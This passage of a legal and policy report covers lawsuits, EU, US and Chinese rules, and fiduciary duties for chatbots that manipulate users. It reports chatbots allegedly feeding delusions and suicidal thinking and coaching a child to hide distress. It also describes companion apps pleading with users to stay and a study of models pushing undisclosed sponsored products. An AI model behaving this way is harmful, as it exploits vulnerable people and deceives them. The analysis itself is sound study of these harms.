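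Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month, according to Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). One came from the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who also took his own life. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking, and they blame its "sycophantic design" and rushed safety testing. Despite the title, National Law Review still listed whether ChatGPT is a product among the questions for the court in May 2026. OpenAI's filings call it "a software-based service". That month Google asked a federal court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported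 In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Both estates sued OpenAI, which asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause his estate's case because of the one in state court. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He decided only that both cases could proceed. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and the federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide, and juries could answer those questions differently.

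Some claimants never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a woman alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Her claims include negligent entrustment (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), a doctrine more often used against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver. It concerns the decision to give a particular person access, so it doesn't depend on a design flaw.

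Cases like hers depend on what the provider knew. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, sued over a shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence would be harder to maintain in seven suits over a school shooting in British Columbia, in which the families allege that OpenAI employees had warned that the user was dangerous (Law360, *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

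People are still filing these suits. Bernard and Hendrix count five private complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026. In three of them, Tech Justice Law (2026) represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who took his own life, and two people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. In November a 13-year-old girl sued Google over Gemini, which she had used on a school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) alleges that the chatbot diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders and coached her to hide her distress from her family. These accounts come from the claimants' lawyers, and no court has tested them.

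### Five extra cases in every 100,000

Causation may be harder to prove than a defect. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users would develop a serious delusion in a given year whatever chatbot they used, and that a flattering design raises the number to 15. The design has caused five extra cases, but nobody can tell from the totals which five. For any one of the 15 people, the probability that the design was responsible is

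(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3.

A claimant in a civil court normally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm. If these figures were the only evidence, all 15 people would lose, and the provider would pay nothing to the five it had harmed. At the same rate, a provider with 100 million users would have harmed 5,000 people.

Claimants who rely on statistics alone must show that the design more than doubled the risk. If ten people would have become ill anyway and the design raised the number to 25, the probability that it caused any one person's illness would be 15/25, or 60 per cent. All 25 could then win, including the ten whose illness it did not cause.

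Claimants usually have better evidence than averages, because a chatbot keeps a transcript. If the probability that the design was responsible is one-third, the odds are 1 to 2. Suppose the man's transcript shows that the chatbot was the first to suggest that the lights carried messages, and that this pattern is six times as common among people the design made ill as among those who would have become ill anyway. The odds rise to 6 to 2, a probability of 75 per cent, and he should win. The figure of six is invented, and experts for the two sides would disagree about the real one. A provider with millions of transcripts can best estimate it, so claimants should ask for that data early.

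California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The chatbot need not be the only cause, which helps plaintiffs who had other problems, but a plaintiff who would have suffered the same harm without it usually cannot meet the test.

Providers often say that their chatbots help many vulnerable people, a claim that can weaken their case on causation. Suppose the same design prevents three of the original ten delusions and causes eight new ones. The total is still 15, but the design caused 8 of them, or 53 per cent. If the total is fixed, each additional delusion that a provider says its design prevented implies one more that the design caused.

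Defendants will also look in a claimant's life for other explanations of the harm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A family that sues over a chatbot can expect similar questions. The Habib family may be less exposed to them than the Raines, because their lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

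A court could avoid the all-or-nothing result by awarding each of the original 15 people a third of their losses. The provider would pay the equivalent of five full awards, which matches the harm it did. American courts rarely do this outside medical cases in which a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery.

### Europe's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles several of these questions in the claimant's favour. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. If a provider substantially modifies a chatbot after that date, the modified version counts as a new product.

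The directive explicitly defines software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. A provider cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect if it controlled that update. However, the preamble also says that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. A provider may argue that a chatbot's replies are information too, which would bring Conway's distinction to Europe.

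A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, the effect of any ability it has to keep learning, and the needs of the group it is meant for. A companion app for lonely people might therefore have to meet a higher standard than a coding assistant.

The directive compensates medically recognised harm to psychological health, which would cover the man with the porch lights but not someone who was merely upset.

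Two further rules deal with the difficulty of proof:

- **Disclosure.** If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Presumptions.** If a product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court presumes causation. If proof remains excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

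Disclosure will matter more in Europe than in the United States, where claimants can already demand internal documents. The presumptions would only partly solve the problem of the 15 users. A claimant would struggle to show that causation is likely when there is only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused the illness. The presumption about typical harm is more promising, because a chatbot that agrees with delusions would be expected to worsen them. But the provider would try to rebut it by pointing out that ten of the 15 would have become ill anyway.

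### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

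John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI because it could discourage systems that do more good than harm. His concern is reasonable because courts see the person a chatbot injured but seldom the people it helped. It applies more to the consumer expectations test, which leaves out benefits, than to the risk-benefit test, which requires a court to weigh them.

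### What a successful claim would achieve

The usual remedy is damages for medical costs, lost earnings and suffering, and an American jury can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Damages can pay for the man's treatment, which an order to stop flattering users would not do. They also give the provider a financial reason to change the design, although a provider that expects to lose only a few cases may prefer to pay.

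Courts in private cases seldom order companies to redesign products, but they can act quickly when someone is in danger. In the stalking case, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the user's account blocked and hand over his chat logs. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended the account the day before the woman sued. Her lawyer said the judge ruled in less than one business day.

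The pressure of litigation has led to larger changes. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats after families sued, though no court had ordered it to. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, explain that a company with a good legal defence can still face heavy pressure to settle, because claimants may get access to its internal tests and design decisions long before trial. They regard this access as a burden on defendants, but for anyone investigating manipulation it is one of the main benefits of a lawsuit, provided the documents become public, which a settlement before trial may prevent.

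Product liability offers little to people whom a chatbot has manipulated but not injured. The readers whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored books suffered no illness, and neither did the voters whose opinions changed after a conversation full of inaccurate claims. The man who bought the annuity would also fail, even if it was a bad purchase, because American courts usually leave purely financial losses to other areas of law and the EU directive does not cover them. The AI LEAD Act would define harm more broadly, to include financial injury and some serious distortions of a person's behaviour. But if the annuity suited him, he would still have to persuade a court that a few remarks about his dead brother had distorted his behaviour badly enough to meet that definition.

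## Setting rules before a chatbot is released

A product liability lawsuit starts with an injury. Safety regulation, the preventive half of the same framing, sets what companies may put on the market and lets an inspector act before a product has hurt anyone. A crash test shows fairly well whether a car design is safe. Legislators haven't found an equivalent test for manipulation, and they have tried four kinds of rule, often in combination.

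| Kind of rule | Example | What a regulator must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a technique | Washington State's ban on companions that feign distress when a child tries to leave | The chatbot used the technique | Providers can switch to a tactic the law doesn't list |
| Ban an effect | The EU's ban on AI that distorts decisions and causes significant harm | The system could change behaviour and was likely to do harm | Proof is slow and expensive |
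| Require a safeguard | California's rule that companions have a procedure for suicidal users | The safeguard was missing | A provider can add it and keep a manipulative design |
| Require testing and reporting | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The provider did not test or report | The provider has a large say in what counts as passing |

A ban is easiest to enforce when the forbidden thing is visible in the output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes an EU ban, which began on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. To enforce it, a regulator needs the image and, for an adult, evidence about consent. But to judge whether the sentence "You said your brother always meant to sort out his finances" was manipulative, the regulator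 would have to know who said it, to whom and why. The EU's older ban on manipulation therefore combines a technique, an effect and a harm.

### Article 5, phrase by phrase

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans some practices whatever safeguards surround them. The first two bans concern manipulation and have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, published two days after the bans began, explain each phrase. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that every case needs its own assessment. The bank's assistant that used a customer's bereavement to sell him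 an annuity is a good test of the wording.

**Technique.** The guidelines describe a manipulative technique as one that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. One example is a system that tailors persuasive messages to someone's personal data, and the remark about the dead brother easily fits that description. The ban also extends to techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so it can cover a companion app that openly pleads with a user to stay.

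The technique must cause **material distortion**, which means that its aim or effect is to change behaviour substantially. An authority only has to show that the technique was likely to change the customer's behaviour, not that it did. The Commission borrows this test from the directive on unfair commercial practices, along with the directive's usual standard of the average person in the targeted group. But it lets authorities consider a specific individual when the manipulation is personalised, because a remark about a dead brother, for example, would have no effect on the average customer.

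**Impaired decision.** The distortion must "appreciably" impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. The man knew about the charge for early withdrawal, but not why the assistant had mentioned his brother. A trial that asked customers to explain why the assistant said what it did would provide useful evidence on this point.

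The case would probably fail the requirement of **significant harm**. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and authorities consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is and how vulnerable the victims are. If the annuity suits the man, he has suffered no financial harm. If it ties up money he needs for medical care, he may have. Harm to many people counts for more, but the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be material. A companion app that wastes about a second of its average user's time each day would not meet the threshold for significant harm, even if its users together lost more than 100,000 hours a year.

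A breach of Article 5(1)(b) is easier to prove in one respect, since there is no need to show that a decision was impaired. The ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, which may include over-indebtedness or temporary unemployment. The guidelines exclude "grievances or loneliness" ("grievances" is probably a slip for "grief") because anyone may experience them. A bereaved man of 61 would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), unless he could show that the assistant had exploited his age.

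BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po, points out that companion apps appeal above all to lonely people, whom Article 5(1)(b) leaves out. BEUC also compares two examples in the guidelines. A companion that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour may fall under the ban, while one that uses human-like features to hold users' attention without causing unhealthy attachment does not. BEUC objects that this allows manipulation up to a threshold.

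The Commission reasonably answers that the Act's highest fines should be for serious cases, and for this reason it says in the guidelines that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. But when it discusses harm, it cites the Act's aim of "a high level of protection" and asks authorities to also consider indirect effects. A regulator and a provider could each quote the guidelines to support opposite conclusions about the same app.

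### True statements and unintended effects

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that Article 5 misses the ways language models usually mislead people. A chatbot can flatter someone or frame an opinion selectively without saying anything false, and without anyone planning it. They read the word "purposefully" as requiring proof of a manipulative purpose, and conclude that the ban will usually not cover this kind of influence.

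The guidelines contradict them on both points. Under the guidelines, the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", including systems that learned to do it from human feedback. The guidelines also cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The drafting history supports the Commission on intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and intended distortion. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the words "or the effect". On this reading, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 could in principle have broken the law.

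A narrower version of the criticism still holds. The guidelines excuse manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent harm. OpenAI could say that it tested the update and withdrew it within days, and an authority would have to decide whether that was enough, given that OpenAI's own testers had doubts. The guidelines are similarly lenient about invented facts if the provider has installed safeguards and told users about the system's limits. Li and colleagues say that notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" mainly protect providers from liability. The Act also still contains the word "purposefully", so a court could adopt Li and colleagues' reading over the Commission's.

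Political persuasion can fall outside the definition of harm. The guidelines recognise that manipulation can distort how people form opinions, which makes Article 5 broader than consumer law. But a voter who changed her mind after hearing many inaccurate claims has suffered no injury, illness or financial loss. The guidelines mention broader societal harms mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals.

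### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine depends on a company's size. If *T* is its worldwide annual turnover, the limit is

- the higher of €35 million and 0.07*T* for a large company, and
- the lower of the two for a small or medium-sized one.

A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a companion start-up with a turnover of €20 million up to €1.4 million. This protects small firms from ruin, but a small firm can have millions of users.

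National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, using the procedures that already apply to unsafe toys and appliances. Anyone who suspects a breach, including a researcher or a rival company, can complain to them. If a case affects several countries, the Commission can decide whether the system is illegal. The authorities have been able to impose fines since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this enforcement system highly fragmented and decentralised.

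The clearest European penalty against a companion app was for data protection failures that are easier to prove than manipulation. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. BEUC reports that the authority found no valid legal basis for using people's data, an inadequate privacy policy and poor age checks.

### Why the code of practice includes manipulation

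The AI Act also regulates the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that a model and a product built on it are subject to separate rules, and that different companies are often responsible for the two. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and any others that the Commission designates.

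The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable models and can spread widely enough to affect public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Manipulation qualifies because one model can hold millions of conversations at once, and a persuasive tendency acquired in training can appear in every product that uses the model. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. It singles out long conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

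Signatories must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and test their models against that limit. They must usually also bring in independent evaluators. Before release they send a report to the EU's AI Office, and afterwards they keep monitoring the model. If they learn that it may have contributed to someone's death, they must report it within ten days, or within fifteen for serious harm to physical or mental health. A rule like this could bring a case like Adam Raine's to a regulator's attention long before a trial.

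The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. Its whole evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The first test of the new powers concerned incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

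The code works better against propaganda than against commercial pressure. If a provider tested the model behind the bank's assistant, it might find nothing wrong, because it was the bank's instructions that led the assistant to use the man's grief to sell to him. Li and colleagues also doubt that computing power is a good guide to risk, since a small model may mislead people just as well as a large one. A companion app can run on a model far below the computing threshold, in which case the code would not apply to it.

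### American chatbot statutes

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that take effect in 2027.

| State | Main duties | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human; refer suicidal users to help | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
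| California | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users might think it human; keep a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; keep sexual content from them | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington | Similar disclosures and protocols; no manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Attorney general and private claimants, under consumer protection law |
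| Oregon | Similar disclosures and protocols; extra protection for minors | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |

California's SB 243 lets individuals sue, so it can be enforced even if no official acts. But a claimant must have been injured by a violation of the law, and emotional manipulation is not a violation. An earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the method that makes slot machines compelling, and from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. A user whose companion chatbot begs her to stay cannot sue under SB 243 over the begging, though she can sue if the company has no suicide protocol and this injures her.

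On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. One of these was putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, which is close to a legal definition of sycophancy. Newsom feared that the bill would in practice ban minors from using such tools, and this was realistic because no provider can promise that its model will never flatter a child. A rule requiring providers to measure flattery and keep it below a set rate would have been easier to obey.

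Washington's law is the most direct attempt to ban techniques. With minors, a companion chatbot may not feign loneliness, guilt or distress when the user wants to leave, use excessive praise to build attachment, urge the child to keep secrets from parents, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going. An official could check the first of these by repeating the goodbye audit by De Freitas and colleagues. However, the most effective tactic in that audit, "I want to say one more thing", expresses no distress, so the state would have to argue that it falls under the law's general category of manipulative engagement.

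### Federal attempts to override the states

Technology companies complain that following fifty sets of state rules would be costly, and the complaint has some merit for small developers. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the proposal, and an attempt to revive it in the annual defence bill also failed.

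President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with losing broadband funding. The order also called for the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. That phrase could matter for manipulation, because every statement the bank's assistant made was truthful. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these laws stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

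The order also called for federal legislation that would leave state child-safety laws in place. This gives a cautious legislator another reason to protect only minors, as Washington did with its list of techniques. Such a law would not protect adults like Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China addresses emotional manipulation and national security in the same set of rules. In April 2026 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and four other departments issued final rules on AI services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, prohibit these services from endangering national security, spreading rumours, fostering emotional dependence or manipulating users into unreasonable decisions.

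Some of the duties go further than any American statute. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must let users leave easily and must remind them of the time after two hours of continuous use. A service needs a security assessment once it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the provider handles dependence and crises as well as forbidden content.

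China's police ministry and market regulator both signed its chatbot rules, so neither can say that manipulation is someone else's job. This avoids a problem that arises elsewhere, when a security agency looks only for foreign enemies and a consumer agency only for dishonest traders. But officials can use the same powers against an app that exploits lonely people and an app that lets them discuss forbidden politics. Providers must also watch conversations for signs of distress, and officials can make a company that reads intimate messages for this purpose report what users say about the government. Another country could adopt the rule that users must be able to leave easily, but not the censorship.

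### Rules that leave the design alone

The most common duty in these laws is to remind people that a chatbot is not human. This helps anyone who is confused, but most users of a companion app already know. A reminder every three hours would also never have appeared in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where people grew attached in sessions of five to ten minutes. A notice would be better timed if it appeared when the app tries to stop someone from leaving, but forbidding the app from doing that would be simpler.

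Age checks can become another substitute for changing the design. Any real check misses some minors and wrongly flags some adults. In a hypothetical app with 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, a check that caught 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the adults would give 10,000 children the adult version and make 45,000 adults prove their age. Checks are still worthwhile for sexual content, which adults may want and children should not see. They are less useful against emotional pressure, which nobody needs the app to apply. BEUC recommends age verification but adds that providers must build protection for children into the platform itself. EU Law Analysis (2025) observes that the trust that makes people easy to manipulate comes from developers' design choices.

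The third difficulty is how the laws define the systems they cover. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, and the maker of a general assistant can say it didn't design its product to do that. Most of the deaths and delusions now before American courts involve ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. California's law instead covers systems capable of meeting someone's social needs, which makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT is exempt. But both states exempt customer service bots, so neither law would apply to the bank's assistant.

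Medical regulation shows that a definition based on a product's declared purpose can miss many products used for that purpose. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues explain in *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) that under EU law a flat wooden stick is a food accessory if its maker sells it for ice lollies, and a medical device if its maker sells it for examining throats. A general chatbot is therefore not a medical device, even if it regularly answers medical questions. They also report that, as of September 2024, regulators in the EU, the United States and Australia had approved none of 1,055 customised health chatbots, though 59 per cent were presented as doctors, therapists or other experts.

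A drafter can avoid much of this by regulating what a system does instead of what type of system it is. A law could forbid any conversational system from using what someone has disclosed about a bereavement, an illness or a fear to sell them something, unless they have asked for advice that depends on that information. The rule would apply to a companion chatbot, a general assistant and a bank's chatbot. An inspector could test compliance by telling the system that their brother had died, asking about annuities, and checking whether the replies use the death to sell them something.

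## Holding the provider to a duty of loyalty

Several scholars and a few legislators want to extend fiduciary law from lawyers and investment advisers to the companies that provide chatbots. Fiduciary law forbids the trusted party in certain relationships to exploit that trust by any means, including means that no legislator thought of. Safety rules, by contrast, have to name the conduct they forbid, such as using a customer's bereavement to sell him an annuity.

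### What a fiduciary owes

People hire a lawyer because they don't know the law, so they can't easily tell whether the advice is good. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one person hands authority to another who knows more and may want something different. A contract helps only a little, because the client doesn't know what to ask for and can't check the work.

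The law imposes duties of care and loyalty on professionals such as lawyers and investment advisers. The duty of care requires competence and diligence, so a lawyer who misses a filing deadline may breach it. The duty of loyalty forbids a lawyer, for example, from using a client's secrets for personal gain. It also requires an investment adviser to remove a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Advice can be careful but disloyal, as when an adviser researches a fund thoroughly and then recommends it for the commission.

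Courts can find a breach of loyalty even if the client lost nothing. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held a lease on behalf of a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could never have had it. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of investment advisers in 1963. Capital Gains Research Bureau had bought shares, recommended them to its subscribers and sold them when the price rose. The Court held that the SEC could force the firm to disclose this practice without proving that the firm meant to injure its clients or that any of them had lost money.

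This strictness makes sense because a client who couldn't judge the advice usually can't prove what better advice would have achieved, and because the adviser holds most of the evidence.

The matching remedy is disgorgement, which makes the fiduciary give up what it gained by being disloyal. In *Burrow v. Arce* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that clients could recover fees from disloyal lawyers without proving any loss, but only for clear and serious breaches. Disgorgement suits manipulation well. If the bank owed the man with the annuity a duty of loyalty and breached it by exploiting his grief, it might have to give up its profit even if the annuity suited him. But he would struggle to prove that the bank owed him that duty, because courts generally regard a bank as doing business with its customers rather than acting on their behalf.

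### From doctors to platforms

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed extending such duties to technology companies in a 2014 blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, and developed the idea in a 2016 article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*. Balkin defined an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties because of a relationship with another person. Facebook and Google know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies and have to trust them. Balkin concluded that the companies should owe users care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and accountants owe their patients and clients. He thought these duties could be narrower than a doctor's. A search company wouldn't have to look after its users' health, but it couldn't win their trust and then use their information against them.

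Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, objected that directors of these companies already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A doctor has occasional conflicts of interest, but a company that sells targeted advertising has one whenever a user logs on. They argued that a strict duty of loyalty would threaten the whole business, while a weaker one would leave the business model unchanged. Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and Pozen also feared that the idea would encourage "an enervating complacency toward online platforms' structural power" and distract legislators from stronger regulation.

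Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must obey the law even when doing so costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first. He added that the duty would rule out some ways of profiting from data and that governments could also enforce competition law. He was right about the legal conflict, but the objection about incentives is harder to answer because a company that profits from disloyalty will read a vague duty as narrowly as it can.

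Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog tried to make the duty more definite in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Under their rule, a company may not process data or design technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. Including design is important for chatbots because a companion app can plead with every user to stay without using any data about them, and a duty confined to data might not cover that.

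### What changes when the platform talks

Balkin based his argument largely on what companies know about people, while Erickson bases the duty on how a chatbot behaves. A provider that designs a system to seem attentive and competent to advise should owe its users the same duty a human adviser would. On this view, the bank's assistant took on the role of an adviser when it recalled that the man lay awake worrying about money, regardless of how the bank's terms of service described the assistant.

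A fiduciary assistant with a conflict of interest would disclose it, remove it or decline to answer. If someone asked Grok about Elon Musk, for example, it could remind the user who owns it. The assistant could still try to be engaging, but not against the user's interests. Erickson argues that the companies that design and deploy an assistant can owe loyalty, in answer to critics who say that a tool cannot. Under this duty, a provider could reduce its obligations by making its assistant colder and less personal, which would probably also make the assistant less able to manipulate people.

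Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman had already turned fiduciary duties into a design procedure in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The designer studies the setting in which the system will work, identifies the people it serves, assesses their best interests, and builds the system to be loyal to those interests and suitably careful. The procedure is mainly for organisations that already owe fiduciary duties and want to automate some of their work. Robo-advisers, which manage investments automatically, owe these duties because they register as investment advisers. Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026) summarises a proposal to develop similar standards for language models, partly through "compliance modules". It would still take a court or a legislature to make the provider of a general assistant a fiduciary.

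Loyalty can be tested without knowing anyone's motives. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* imagines a shopper called Bob who asks an AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A tester could repeat Bob's request many times and change only whether a manufacturer pays. Let *p*₁ be the share of answers that recommend its dishwasher when it pays, and *p*₀ the share when it doesn't. For a loyal agent,

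*p*₁ − *p*₀ = 0,

apart from chance variation. The test detects disloyalty even if the dishwasher is a good one. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, offers a broader framework for testing agents, commissioned by a Stanford research initiative.

### Advertising and financial advice

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) reports that Meta has begun to use people's chats to target advertising.

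When Figueroa (2026) surveyed companion apps in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, they had not fully adopted advertising within conversations, but they already used affection to sell their own subscriptions. The researcher Claire Boine had set Replika to friendship mode, but after sixteen messages it told her "I miss you" and offered to send a selfie. The picture was blurred, and seeing it clearly required a subscription. Figueroa wants a firm legal boundary between commercial and personal conversations, with a ban on undisclosed promotion in the personal ones.

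A payment that changes the answer itself is more serious than a labelled advertisement beside the answer. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* describes a study of how models behave when they have an incentive to promote sponsored products. Most of the time they recommended the more expensive sponsored product, even when an identical one cost half as much. Their answers did not disclose that a company had paid for the recommendation, and some promoted payday loans. The study is evidence of what models will do under such incentives, but it does not show that any provider has secretly introduced them.

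Many people already ask chatbots about money. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 volunteers in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. Half of the Americans and 44 per cent of the Indians had at least one conversation about financial services. Users wanted help with a judgement in 58.6 per cent of these conversations in the United States and 49.7 per cent in India, and asked the AI to carry out a financial task in only 0.3 and 0.1 per cent respectively.

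The larger figures overstate how much advice people sought because they include problems such as disputed charges. The software that sorted the conversations also made a fair number of mistakes. But 17 to 18 per cent of the conversations involved comparing financial products or strategies. A duty that applied only when an agent moved someone's money would miss nearly all of this influence.

### A loan with a hidden commission

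Suppose a café owner asks a general assistant where to borrow $20,000 for three years. A credit union would charge her 9 per cent interest and an online lender 14 per cent. The online lender pays the assistant's provider $600 for every loan that starts in a conversation. The assistant recommends the online lender and correctly says that it decides quickly, but mentions neither the credit union nor the payment.

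For a loan of *P* at a monthly interest rate *r* over *n* months, the monthly payment is

*M* = *Pr* / [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)].

She would pay about $636 a month to the credit union and $684 to the online lender, a difference of about $1,700 over the three years.

The café owner would probably have no fiduciary claim in the United States today. An ordinary business loan isn't a security, so the law on investment advisers doesn't help her, and the provider never agreed to act for her. The UK Supreme Court decided a similar question in August 2025, in cases about commissions that lenders had paid car dealers for arranging customers' loans. It held that the dealers were not fiduciaries because they were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One buyer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the commission was 55 per cent of the total charge for his credit, and the court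 awarded him the amount of the commission. The café owner has a stronger argument for a duty of loyalty than the car buyers had, because a general assistant doesn't appear to be selling anything.

If a legislature imposed the duty, the $600 would be a conflict of interest, and the provider would need her informed consent. The word "Sponsored" would not be enough, because she wouldn't learn from it how much the lender paid or that a cheaper loan had been left out. In the book trial by Salvi and colleagues, most of the steering persisted despite labels and a warning, so the provider would do better to refuse commissions on loans. If the provider breached the duty, her remedy would depend on what she could prove.

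| What happened | Damages | Disgorgement |
|---|---|---|
| She would otherwise have chosen the credit union | About $1,700 | $600 |
| She can't prove what she would have chosen | Nothing | $600 |
| The online lender was also the cheapest | Nothing | $600 |

Courts differ on whether someone in the first position can collect both sums.

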